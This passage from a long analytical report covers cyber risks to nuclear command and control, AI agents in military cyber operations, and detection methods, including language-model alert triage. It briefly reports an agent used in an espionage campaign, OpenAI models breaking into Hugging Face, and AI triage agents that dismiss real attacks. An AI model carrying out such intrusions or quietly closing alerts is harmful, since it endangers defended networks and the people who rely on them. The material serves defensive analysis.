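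Attackers face the same calculation and have less reason to resist it. If a spy's software agent makes a mistake, the spy may lose access to one target, but a mistake by a defender's agent can shut down the defender's own network. A policy that relaxes human control in wartime would relax it when wrongly disconnecting a system would do the most harm. In peacetime the Army could at least find out how often its agents are wrong.

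### The Air Force's plan and the nuclear networks

The 16th Air Force runs and defends the US Air Force's networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, presented a new defensive plan in August 2026. The Air Force's own summary, Guzman's *16th Air Force Advances Cyber Defenses*, lists the plan's four parts: watching and hardening networks around the clock, giving priority to key networks, imposing consequences on attackers, and redesigning networks so that an intruder can't move far.

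Only the second part concerns nuclear weapons. Hensley named nuclear command and control networks among the priorities, according to Breaking Defense's *With AI hackers in mind, Air Forces Cyber develops defensive 'campaign plan'*. The Air Force's summary mentions only "key networks and critical infrastructure". Neither account describes agents defending the nuclear networks. Hensley described monitoring by airmen in operations centres and by protection teams who respond to incidents.

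No public evidence shows AI agents running inside the NC3 systems of the United States or any other country. Rudd says Cyber Command helps Strategic Command strengthen its defences, but he doesn't link this to agents. The Army's agents search the Pentagon's general network, and it isn't public whether the part they search includes any nuclear sub-system. Entanglement makes this a reasonable question, but an agent on a shared network would not necessarily have access to the nuclear messages on it.

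The redesign is perhaps the most useful part of the plan, because it doesn't depend on responding faster than the attacker. If a network is divided into small compartments and checks every user at each boundary, a fast attacker meets the same barriers as a slow one. The barriers work without a person reacting in time or a machine deciding whether an attack is under way.

### The American strategy and other countries

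*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, released by the White House on 6 March 2026, promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to expand both network defence and disruption, according to a passage quoted by Cyber Daily. The commitment covers attack as well as defence, because "disruption" here means interfering with an adversary's operations. The passage calls for doing this "securely" but does not specify what a person must approve.

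Kraprayoon and Ee, in *When AI runs the operations*, see in the strategy a large shift from using AI as a security tool to using agents for defence and attack. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), however, finds that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier government policy. Both can be right, because the goals are familiar but the promise about agents is new. Kraprayoon and Ee expect governments to work towards agents that can run whole campaigns at the level of the best state hackers. They argue that policymakers must also make sure their own use of such agents doesn't create new risks.

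Much less is known about official policy elsewhere. Sutton says that Chinese state-backed groups have gained access to critical American infrastructure, which they could use to disrupt military logistics in a war. She expects China to use AI to do more of this, and faster. This is an official's forecast about a rival. The Anthropic case supports it, but neither shows what China's military lets its agents do without approval.

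There is less public evidence about Russia. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malicious software that used a language model to write some of its commands during an attack. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a group that Western governments identify with Russian military intelligence. The model was used for a much narrower task than in the Anthropic case. Russia has not published anything comparable to the statements by Novotny or Eubank.

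Britain announced in May 2025 that it would create a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command to lead the defence of military networks and help coordinate attacks. It is not publicly known whether agents work on those networks or what they may do alone.

### Machines that find and repair flaws

The best measurements of automated defence come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the military research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. The seven finalist teams built systems that searched for flaws in widely used open-source software and wrote repairs, with no human help during the scored round. *SoK* (2026), a detailed analysis of the contest, calls it the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems of this kind.

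DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing systems together found 54 and repaired 43 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 | |
| Found | 54 | 86% of those planted |
| Repaired | 43 | 68% of those planted, 80% of those found |
| Real flaws found by chance | 18 | |
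| Repairs written for real flaws | 11 | 61% of those found |

Some news reports give lower shares, because DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70. The teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, and each task cost about $152. In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 per cent.

The 18 real flaws are a more convincing test of the systems than the planted ones, because nobody designed them to be found. But CyberScoop reports that all 11 repairs were to Java programs, and that the systems repaired none of the six real flaws in C programs. C is common in operating systems and in the software built into equipment, so the failure could matter for military hardware. Six cases are too few to be sure that the systems are worse with C, especially since they did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws.

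The totals combine the results of seven systems, so they overstate what any one of them would achieve. The teams could also read the source code, and they only lost points for a bad repair. On a system that carries launch orders, a faulty repair could stop a genuine message from getting through, and engineers would want to test any repair for much longer than 45 minutes. The results are from August 2025, and newer models would probably write better repairs, but they wouldn't shorten the tests by much.

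### Has automation favoured attackers or defenders?

In live operations, attackers have so far gained more than defenders. The Anthropic case is the best evidence, because a small number of people used an agent to target many organisations at once and got into several of them. In August, Hensley claimed that agents cut work that once took months or years to "minutes and seconds". He gave no figures and was arguing for stronger defences, but the hours in Anthropic's records are short enough to support his general point that agents make this work much faster.

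The main reason is probably that mistakes do less harm to attackers than to defenders. When Claude invented a password, the login failed and the operators lost some time. If a defender's agent invented an intrusion and acted on it, it could disconnect a healthy system. Even at the same error rate, defenders therefore have more reason to keep people in charge, which makes their response slower.

There is also strong evidence that automation helps defenders. The clearest comes from DARPA's contest, because every flaw that a machine finds and repairs in advance is closed to all attackers, human or not. Roman describes an Army project that used AI to uncover hidden enemy control channels in minutes instead of days. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company used an AI model on its own computers to deal with the intrusion. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse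 the large amounts of data generated by their inquiry into the espionage campaign. These last three examples concern analysis after a break-in, when speed limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

The public record is also incomplete for both defence and attack. Successful automated defences rarely make the news, and most military results are secret, so defenders may be doing better than they appear. The 2025 campaign came to light because the attackers ran it through a company that could see what its model was doing. Nobody would have had that view if they had run an openly available model on their own computers.

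Much of the defenders' delay has nothing to do with AI. Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw in its portal after receiving an email that described it. DARPA's systems wrote a repair in under an hour. To benefit from that speed, a government would first have to read reports of flaws and test repairs faster.

The balance between attack and defence may be different for nuclear networks. The strongest AI models run on large groups of specialised computers, so an attacker's agent could not easily use one from inside a network with no outside connection. The defender could install a model there. But operators of such a network have to test every change carefully, so a flaw that a machine finds in an afternoon could stay unpatched for months.

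## Finding where a cyber attack could reach nuclear command and control

Protecting a nuclear network from cyber attack starts with working out which parts hackers could reach and what they could do there. The detailed findings are secret, but the method is ordinary engineering, and some audits are public.

### How an assessor maps exposure

Finding where a cyber attack could reach NC3 starts with a list of its sub-systems. An older GAO review, which Air & Space Forces Magazine summarised, found that the Air Force had 70 per cent of the Pentagon's NC3 systems, and that this share included 62 component systems. Among the most expensive were a program for mission planning, a receiver for very low frequency radio and the equipment for the president's conference calls.

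The assessor then traces the connections between systems. Any two of the 62 systems could in principle exchange data, so there are 62 × 61 / 2 = 1,891 pairs to check. With 250 systems, there would be 31,125. Most pairs have no link, but somebody has to confirm that and check again after each upgrade. A laptop counts as a connection if a technician plugs it into two systems in turn, and so does a spare part that arrives with software on it.

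For each sub-system, the assessor asks what would happen if it stopped working (loss of availability), if someone altered its data or software (loss of integrity), or if an enemy could read what it holds (loss of secrecy).

| Sub-system | Loss of availability | Loss of integrity | Loss of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software for warning satellites | Officers can't confirm a radar warning | A false attack appears, or a real one doesn't | An enemy learns what the satellites miss |
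| Readiness reports | Staff have to telephone the units | The president chooses a strike with missiles that don't work | An enemy learns which forces are out of service |
| Message network | An order arrives late or not at all | Crews reject a damaged order, or receive a false one | An enemy learns that an order is on its way |
| Maintenance equipment | Repairs stop | A technician installs altered software | An enemy learns how the weapon works |

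A loss of availability threatens the "always" half of the always/never requirement, and people usually notice it quickly. A loss of integrity, in which data are altered, can threaten either half and may go unnoticed until someone relies on the data. The false alarms of June 1980 came from a loss of integrity that no attacker caused.

The last step is to look for common-cause failures between a sub-system and its backup. Two radio networks on different frequencies are a poor backup for each other if the same company writes the software for both.

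### Routes into an isolated network

Some nuclear networks have no link to the internet, a form of protection known as an air gap. In a study for the US State Department, *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) point to Stuxnet as proof that an air gap can fail. They advise defenders to assume that an attacker is already inside the network.

Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In 2020, hackers identified by the US government as Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, including the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that makes and maintains American warheads. The Energy Department said the code had reached only business networks.

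GAO later found that gaps in oversight left the NNSA with "little assurance" that its subcontractors protect sensitive information. The NNSA had fully adopted only four of six basic security practices in its ordinary computer systems, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*. Drawings stolen from a subcontractor would help someone trying to tamper with a warhead, though neither finding shows that anyone could do so.

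An attacker may not need to enter a nuclear network that accepts outside data. Wehsener and colleagues warn that an enemy could falsify the data that flow into an AI model. Shared conventional networks add entry points because more people use them and more suppliers maintain them.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon also wants to use more commercial systems in future NC3. A commercial satellite network gives an order one more route to the forces. However, Shabbir (2026), in *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*, argues that mixing commercial systems into NC3 endangers the space systems, presumably because it gives an enemy a military reason to attack them.

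### What old hardware protects, and what modernisation changes

Until 2019 the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a computer network that carries messages to the nuclear forces. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron maintained the network, told the website C4ISRNET, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." Without an internet-style address, a computer is out of reach of the usual remote attacks, and hardly anyone writes malicious software for a machine from the 1970s. But an attacker could still tamper with its disks or spare parts before they are delivered.

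Many older links also run directly from one point to another, so an attacker who taps into one doesn't automatically reach the rest. Warheads are even harder to reach. According to HSToday, NNSA officials told GAO that because current warheads are old, they contain little information technology that is at risk, but that warheads entering service after 2030 may contain more.

Modernisation removes some of this protection. Newer communications split messages into packets and send them through shared routers, as the internet does. If an attack destroys one route, the packets can take another, which is a great advantage in a nuclear war. But routers that connect many systems also give an intruder more systems to reach. Hays adds that defenders of the old analogue equipment faced few of today's problems with network and supply-chain security.

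Keeping the old equipment doesn't solve the problem either. Parts run out, and the people who understand the machines retire. Some old designs also lack strong encryption or any way to record who did what. The most ambitious replacement program is Sentinel, which includes a missile to succeed Minuteman III and more than 600 facilities in five states. GAO found software delays in the new missile and risks in keeping the old one longer, according to *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (Scanlon, 2026). The Air Force will probably have to defend both missile systems at once for years.

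### What the auditors found

According to a summary by HSToday, GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) found that the Pentagon's own testers took control of weapons under development with fairly simple tools, mostly without anyone noticing. They succeeded partly because of poor passwords and unencrypted communications. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Programme officials nevertheless believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

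One reason, according to Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018), was that the Pentagon had concentrated on protecting its office networks rather than its weapons. GAO didn't say publicly which weapons its findings applied to, so the findings can't show how secure NC3 is. They are better evidence about the officials' judgement, because officials who were wrong about one kind of weapon may also be wrong about another.

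Two studies from the same year dealt with nuclear weapons directly. Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London research institute, listed about a dozen possible weak points, including satellite navigation and weather data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative examined four scenarios: a false warning, a break in communications, a flaw planted through a supplier, and the theft of a weapon after hackers disabled its guards' equipment. Both teams worked from open sources and expert opinion, so they established what could go wrong but not how likely it was.

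In late 2017, Congress ordered a yearly assessment of how well NC3 would withstand cyber attacks. The defence act for 2022 added an independent "Failsafe Review" of risks that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent nuclear use, and the act for 2024 required a cyber defence plan for NC3 based on actual threats. These laws require much of what the 2018 studies recommended, but the public can't see whether the systems have improved.

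The newest official evidence is thin. On 12 January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general opened an audit of NC3 cybersecurity. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026), the audit will assess how effectively the department has reduced the risks to "high-risk" NC3 systems. The phrase suggests that someone has ranked the systems by risk, which is encouraging, but the auditors have announced no findings. On warheads, GAO still describes the NNSA's work on cyber risks to specific weapons and manufacturing equipment as in its early stages.

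Independent testing may also have weakened. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the Pentagon's office for operational testing to cut its staff. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports GAO's conclusion that the cuts make it more likely that weapons will reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". GAO did not identify a faulty weapon, and the gap in expertise that the article names is in electronic warfare. But the alarming results of 2018 came from operational tests, so similar flaws could go undetected with fewer testers.

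### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the US land-based force, for nearly an hour. The computers in a squadron's five underground launch centres take turns querying each missile. An official told The Atlantic at the time that one computer had started transmitting out of turn, which caused the missiles to return error codes. The crews took all five centres off the network, then restarted four one at a time.

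The Air Force traced the fault to a badly seated circuit card, not an attack. But an attack on availability could look the same, and at first the crews had no way to tell the difference.

Crews on the airborne command post, the backup, could still have launched the missiles by radio if a valid order had arrived, and the bombers, the submarines and the other 400 land-based missiles were unaffected. The outage therefore did very little to weaken "always", the ability to launch when ordered. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, was more worried about "never", pointing out that during the outage the underground crews couldn't have detected or cancelled an unauthorised attempt to launch.

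Blair later wrote in The New York Times that President Obama had ordered a wider search for weaknesses, which found that hackers could have used network connections at the silos to shut down the missiles' guidance. He also wrote that in the 1990s the Pentagon learned that outsiders might have been able to take over a Navy transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines. The Navy then required crews to check any unexpected order against a second source. Blair relied on unnamed officials for both accounts. If he was right about the silos, their isolation was less complete than its defenders believed.

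### What cryptography does for a nuclear order

Encryption hides the content of an order. Authentication, which matters more here, lets the crew check that the order came from someone with the right secret and that nobody has changed it on the way. A timestamp or serial number in the message can also help the crew reject a genuine exercise message that an enemy has recorded and sent again later.

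The sealed cards that launch crews use are a simple form of authentication. The sender and the crew hold matching secrets that someone distributed in advance. Suppose, as an invented example, that the secret is six random characters, each a letter or a digit. There are

36⁶ ≈ 2.2 billion

possible codes, so a forger with one attempt has a chance of about one in 2.2 billion. Cleverer mathematics wouldn't help, because a truly random code has no pattern to discover. The forger would have to steal it.

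Distributing secrets in advance is impractical for thousands of computers that change all the time. Most modern networks therefore rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two machines agree on a secret over an open line, or check a digital signature, without having shared a secret beforehand. Its security depends on a mathematical problem that is easy to set and very hard to solve. In RSA, a common method, the problem is finding the factors of a huge number. Anyone who found a fast solution could forge signatures on messages or, more usefully for an attacker, on software updates.

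Even unbreakable cryptography can't restore a cut link or reveal that a signed message is wrong. False data from a hacked radar would arrive properly encrypted and pass every cryptographic check.

### The warnings of December 2026

In a press release of 2 December, the NSA (2026), the US agency for codes and electronic spying, advised operators of "national security systems" to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to resist quantum computers (NSA, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). The agency cited discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use. It told operators to list everywhere they use vulnerable methods, rank the risks and replace those methods, along with the hardware if necessary. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 new purchases for these systems must resist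 quantum attack.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, but said that the weaknesses do not affect the new American post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Their statement makes clear that the NSA's warning is unrelated to Anthropic's earlier papers on lattice cryptography, although Otto had connected them.

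Neither the NSA nor the companies linked the findings to nuclear weapons or their command systems. The nuclear reference in Raw Story's *NSA 'red alert' sets off mass freakout over 'nuclear secrets' threat* (2026) comes from a social media post by Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security official, who wrote that encryption protects everything from bank accounts to "our nuclear secrets". He mentioned these as an example of secret information and didn't claim to know of a weakness in NC3.

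The advice applies to nuclear command networks, because US law counts systems for the command and control of military forces as national security systems. But it gives little reason to think that those networks are in danger now. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that none of the methods the NSA wants operators to find and remove is approved for national security systems, though the agency evidently suspects that some operators use them anyway.

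Launch orders are probably among the things least at risk, if crews still authenticate them with secrets distributed in advance. The software built into the equipment is a bigger worry. The NSA warns that the signatures a device uses to check this software may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A radio or launch computer bought this year may stay in service for decades, so a poor choice of signature now could last just as long.

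According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. A launch order needs to stay secret for less than an hour, but a description of how the network works could still be useful to an enemy 20 years from now. By contrast, an attacker who breaks a digital signature can use it to forge orders only from then on.

### When spying looks like preparation for an attack

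Spies and saboteurs need much the same access to a network. Both have to get in, learn how it works and avoid detection, and a program that copies files can often download another that deletes them. A government that finds an intruder in its warning system therefore cannot tell from what the intruder has done so far what the intruder would have done in a war.

Bayes' rule shows how little the technical evidence may help:

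odds of attack after finding the traces = odds before × P(traces if attack) / P(traces if spying)

If spies and saboteurs leave the same traces, the fraction equals one and finding those traces doesn't change the odds officials started with. In an invented example, they might put the odds of a planned attack at 1 to 50 in a quiet year and 1 to 3 in a crisis, on the same evidence.

Responding to an intrusion can make matters worse. Defenders may disconnect part of the network to remove the intruder, which weakens their own warning or communications when they most need them. They may also disperse missiles as a precaution, which the other side would see by satellite. Wehsener and colleagues fear that commanders who doubt their communications would feel more pressure to use their weapons before losing them.

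The intruder's government may not have meant to enter a nuclear system. Because conventional and nuclear systems are entangled, a spy looking for conventional war plans could end up in a network that also carries nuclear warnings. An AI agent could also enter such a network without anyone having chosen it as a target.

There is no publicly known case of a cyber intrusion leading a government to raise its nuclear alert level. After SolarWinds, the United States imposed sanctions and expelled Russian diplomats, although the hackers had breached the agency that builds its warheads. This response is mildly reassuring, but the intrusion happened in peacetime and affected business networks. The Congressional Research Service notes that American officials have said an attack on NC3 would be highly escalatory. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on nuclear command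 and warning systems among those that might justify a nuclear response. Wehsener and colleagues concede that nobody has established how escalatory such attacks would be in practice.

### Could states agree to leave each other's systems alone?

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed in 2014 that the United States, Russia and China agree not to intrude into one another's nuclear command systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative made a similar recommendation in 2018. The idea is attractive because each government has a strong interest in its rivals' systems working properly. A false alarm in Russia's warning network, for example, could lead to American deaths.

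An agreement not to hack nuclear command and control would face serious obstacles. No inspector can confirm that a country isn't hacking another, and a hacker can disguise where an attack came from. Military planners may also want the option of disabling an enemy's launch orders in a war. Intelligence agencies would lose a way of learning whether a rival was preparing to strike, and hacking sometimes provides the best evidence that it isn't.

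The parties would also have to define what was off limits. A partial precedent is the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations, under which they exchange lists of the sites every year. Listing reactors reveals little because they are hard to hide, but an enemy could use a list of NC3 networks to work out where to look. Without such a list, though, a hacker in a shared network could claim not to have known that it carried nuclear data.

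A ban could make the remaining intrusions more alarming. Suppose a government would otherwise find 20 spying operations and one preparation for attack. If the ban stopped 18 of the spying operations but not the attacker, the chance that a given intrusion was preparation for attack would rise from one in 21 to one in three. The ban would still be worth having if it prevented enough false alarms, but governments would need a quick way to explain the intrusions that still happened.

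In a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems or related communications, if the interference could create such a risk. The agreement has no end date, and its wording is broad enough to cover hacking. China isn't a party. Extending the duty to China, and agreeing in advance which officials would make contact, would be easier than banning all intrusion, because no one would have to reveal a network or give up spying. But the arrangement would depend on a rival believing a denial during a crisis, and an intelligence agency would often rather watch an intruder quietly than admit to having found one.

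## Recognising an intrusion from patterns in data

A government must detect an intrusion before it can remove the intruder or ask a rival about it. Defenders look for signs of intrusion mainly in records of what computers and their users do. A large network produces millions of these records a day, so software searches them first. Its designers decide what to record, how to model normal activity, which detection method to use, what threshold triggers an alert, how to combine related alerts and which ones to pass to an analyst.

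### What to record, and what counts as normal

Most monitoring software records logins, connections between machines, programs that start and files that users open. On an encrypted network it may record only the sender, receiver, time and size of each message, but even these show when a machine contacts another for the first time. Gabriel Nimbus, the US Army's platform for defensive data, also supports monitoring users' activity, according to Garrett. Recording more carries a risk, because every monitor needs a connection to the network it watches, and an attacker might use that connection. Engineers can limit this risk with hardware that lets data leave the network but not enter it.

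The software also has to know which records belong together. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated the network of a large technology company, with 200 people, 35 kinds of log and about 415,000 events a day. When he removed the list of who owned which device, false alarms rose by 64 per cent, because the software treated a person's account and laptop as unrelated. Canale is an independent researcher working alone, and he notes that his simulated network is better monitored than a real one, so his good results are best cases.

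Software usually learns what is normal from days or weeks of past activity, and its picture of normal has to be quite specific. In Canale's simulation, some attackers copied whole databases, which looks much like a nightly backup. Software that compared each transfer with the usual amount for that user, table and hour found 29 of 39 such thefts without adding false alarms. Versions that ignored the hour flagged the backups and missed most of one type of theft. Canale wrote this check after noticing that his other methods missed these thefts, so the result shows that a known gap can be closed, but not that the software would have found an unexpected one.

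The training records should contain no attacks, because if an intruder is already in the network, the software learns to treat the intruder's activity as normal. This is a problem for nuclear networks, since Wehsener and colleagues advise the networks' defenders to assume that an attacker is already inside.

### Methods of detection

Signature matching compares each event with traces of known attacks, such as the address of a server that hackers have used before. Its rules are easy to inspect, but they can raise a very large number of alerts. Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, studied the rules of a commercial security operations centre, a team that monitors networks for its clients. Over 390 days, the rules raised about 30 million alerts at two organisations, and the centre recorded 42 incidents there, a ratio of about 700,000 alerts per incident. The analysts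 saw fewer alerts than this, because the total includes those from rules that the centre had switched off as too noisy. The centre also counted an incident only if at least one step of an attack had succeeded. A minority of the rules caused most of the alerts, and the vast majority never fired.

Anomaly detection means learning what normal activity looks like and flagging departures from it. A simple anomaly score for an event *x* is

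A(x) = −log₁₀ P(x)

where *P(x)* is the estimated probability of that event in normal activity. Something that accounts for one event in 1,000 scores 3, and something that accounts for one in a million scores 6. With a threshold of 5, the software flags anything rarer than one in 100,000. Suppose an officer logs in to a planning server 999 times out of 1,000 and to a message server once. The message server scores 3, so there is no alert. A server the officer has never used has an estimated probability close to zero and gets a much higher score. The method can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it measures only how rare an event is, and the officer may simply have a new job.

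A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as hostile or harmless. The best field evidence comes from the security company Sophos. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a classifier trained there to predict which alerts analysts would investigate. Much of its input is a running count of how analysts recently handled similar alerts, at the same client and elsewhere. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61 per cent of them before an analyst saw them. After people reviewed a sample of the closed alerts, the company estimated a false-negative rate of 1.36 per cent, or less than one wrongly closed alert per client per week. For all but two of the wrongly closed alerts, the same incident raised other alerts that reached an analyst.

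These are a vendor's own figures, but they come from real attackers and analysts over half a year, which makes them more convincing than most laboratory results. Their main weakness is that the analysts' judgement is assumed to be correct. If a skilled spy's activity looked harmless to the analysts too, closing the alert would count as a success.

Graph methods treat each machine as a point and each login as a line between two points. They are meant to catch lateral movement, the use of one compromised machine to get into the next. When an intruder uses a stolen password, each login may look legitimate even though the connection is very unusual. *CyberGFM* (2026) gives the example of a user in human resources who logs in as an administrator on the server that controls everyone's accounts. *Designing a reliable lateral movement detector using a graph foundation model* (2025) scores a connection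 using its type and time as well as the two machines involved.

*Hopper* (2021) tested a login graph on 15 months of data from the file-storage company Dropbox. The data contained no known real attack, so the test used 326 simulated ones and one that Dropbox's red team (employees who play the attacker) had carried out. The system detected 94.5 per cent of these attacks, with an average of nine false alarms a day. More elaborate graph software isn't necessarily better. In Canale's simulation, a neural network ranked an attacker's connection above a harmless one 64 to 70 per cent of the time, while a simple count of each point's connections did so at least 90 per cent of the time.

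| Method | What it looks for | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature matching | Traces of known attacks | People can read the rules | Misses attacks nobody has described |
| Anomaly detection | Rare or new behaviour | Can catch unknown attacks | Flags harmless changes |
| Supervised classifier | Similarity to labelled examples | Improves as analysts work | Needs many correct labels |
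| Login graph | Unlikely connections | Can catch an intruder with a valid password | Administrators make odd connections too |
| Language model | Meaning of an alert in its context | Can look for further evidence | May dismiss a real attack with a plausible explanation |

### Why a good detector produces mostly false alerts

Designers choose the threshold by balancing missed attacks against false alarms. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that a detector wrongly flags, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real. Because attacks are so rare, a detector with a very low false-positive rate can still have very poor precision. Axelsson (2000) made this argument with Bayes' rule in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and it still explains much of the trouble with intrusion detection.

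Take an invented network with 10 million events a day, 10 of them hostile. A detector catches 99 per cent of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, so its precision is

9.9 / (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

An analyst who spent five minutes on each alert would need more than 800 hours to review one day's alerts. A second check, applied only to the alerts, can greatly reduce this workload.

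| | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| With an independent check that keeps 90% of true and 0.1% of false alerts | 8.9 | 10 | 47% |
| With a check that shares some of the first detector's errors and keeps 10% of false alerts | 8.9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The independent check misses one more hostile event a day, a small loss compared with the 9,990 false alerts it removes. But two programs that read the same log are unlikely to be independent, since an odd but harmless entry can trigger a false alert in both. As with warning sensors, common-cause failures remove much of the benefit of a second check.

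Real operations centres face similar proportions. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites one that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent, or between two and 13 a day, were true attacks. Almost half the alerts came from rules that worked as intended but detected activity with a legitimate business reason.

Axelsson used a much smaller network, with a million records a day and two intrusions that each left ten records. Even if the detector caught everything and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alerts would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98 per cent of its alerts would be false. He expected that the person in charge would learn to ignore such an alarm, though he inferred this from studies of power stations and factories because nobody had tested it in computer security.

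His argument is less discouraging if an intrusion leaves many traces, because defenders need to notice only one of them. Suppose that the ten hostile events in the larger network belong to the same intruder, and that a stricter threshold catches only 30 per cent of hostile events but wrongly flags just one harmless event in 100,000. The number of false alerts falls from 10,000 to 100 a day. If the detections are independent, the chance of catching at least one of the ten events is still

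1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

A detector that misses most hostile events can therefore be the better choice.

### Adding up weak signals

Software can also combine several weak signs about the same person or machine. In Canale's system, each one has a risk *r* between 0 and 1, and a new signal with weight *w* raises it:

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Starting from zero, one signal with a weight of 0.5 raises the risk to 0.5, and a second of the same weight raises it to 0.75. The system sends an alert at 0.7, so in this case it needs both signals. Giving less weight to rules that fire often cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day, while the share of attacks detected stayed at 62 per cent.

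The best version also passed part of the risk along links between accounts, devices and programs. It found 71 per cent of the attacks with no more than ten false alarms a day. Ordinary rules with exceptions for normal activity found 52 per cent, and untuned signatures found none within that limit.

The system also has to give less weight to suspicious activity as time passes. In the main tests, the risk halved every six hours. When Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24 hours, false alarms rose from about 10 to 120 a day. But a short half-life would help a spy who did only one suspicious thing a week, and an intruder in a nuclear network would have good reason to be that patient.

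### Language models that sort alerts

Analysts triage the remaining alerts, and language models now do some of this work. They can read an alert, search the surrounding logs and explain their conclusion. A model's errors matter most when it closes an alert, because nobody may look at that alert again.

In Canale's simulation, language models removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms. They also closed so many real alerts that the analysts' queue lost 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks that earlier stages had found. Canale then used fixed rules to send the riskiest alerts straight to people, and let the model close others only when it was very confident. With Google's Gemini 4 in this limited role, false alarms fell from about 18 to 6 a day. Of the attacks that earlier stages had detected, the model lost none of 127 in the first set of tests and four of 128 in the second. The design seems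 sound, but the whole system detected only 17 per cent of attacks of the types that Canale had kept out of the tuning.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested five common ways of organising a language model's investigation of security alerts. They replayed four days of recorded activity and gave each design the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. Every design missed at least 40 per cent of the attack alerts. The models often treated an empty search result as evidence that the activity was harmless. When their searches returned nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88 per cent of attack alerts. Asking a model to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones.

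The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it from a separate context, and a third judges between them and demands stronger evidence before closing an alert. It missed only 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts and sent 18 per cent of all alerts to analysts. The improvement is large, but the test was easier than it sounds, because two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98 per cent of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The new system's success is therefore less striking, and it is more surprising that the five common designs failed. Only two of the alerts came from an attacker gaining higher privileges, which is closer to what a spy would do in a command network.

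Results in other tests range from near perfect to worse than chance. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found that GPT-5 judged 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one set and 34 of 35 in another, though the second set contained only five real attacks and the model missed one of them. In *CT0* (2026), a model chose a quarter of a simulated alert queue for review and included 6 per cent of the alert groups linked to attacks. Random selection would have included about 25 per cent, and sorting by the number of alerts in each group included 42 per cent. The model had little more than rule names and rough counts, so its result reflects missing context more than the general ability of language models.

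Even a strong test result may not be enough when attacks are rare. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent recognised 97 per cent of real attacks and rejected 73 per cent of false alerts, but 475 of the 794 cases were real. If the same agent sorted the invented network's 10,000 false and 10 true alerts, it would still pass on about 2,660 false ones, and precision would rise only from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. Human analysts would do little better, since by the paper's estimate they reject 70 to 80 per cent of false alerts. The biggest gains therefore usually have to come earlier, from better rules and better combination.

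Analysts' verdicts on alerts could improve the detectors. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, finds that current systems make only partial use of this feedback. It warns that software which learns to suppress unwanted alerts could develop blind spots that an attacker controls.

### Why a command network may be easier to watch

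An office network changes constantly as people join, travel and install software. A nuclear command network has fewer users with narrower duties, and its messages follow set formats and often a timetable. Fewer events produce fewer false alerts, and because the traffic is regular, a detector can flag smaller deviations.

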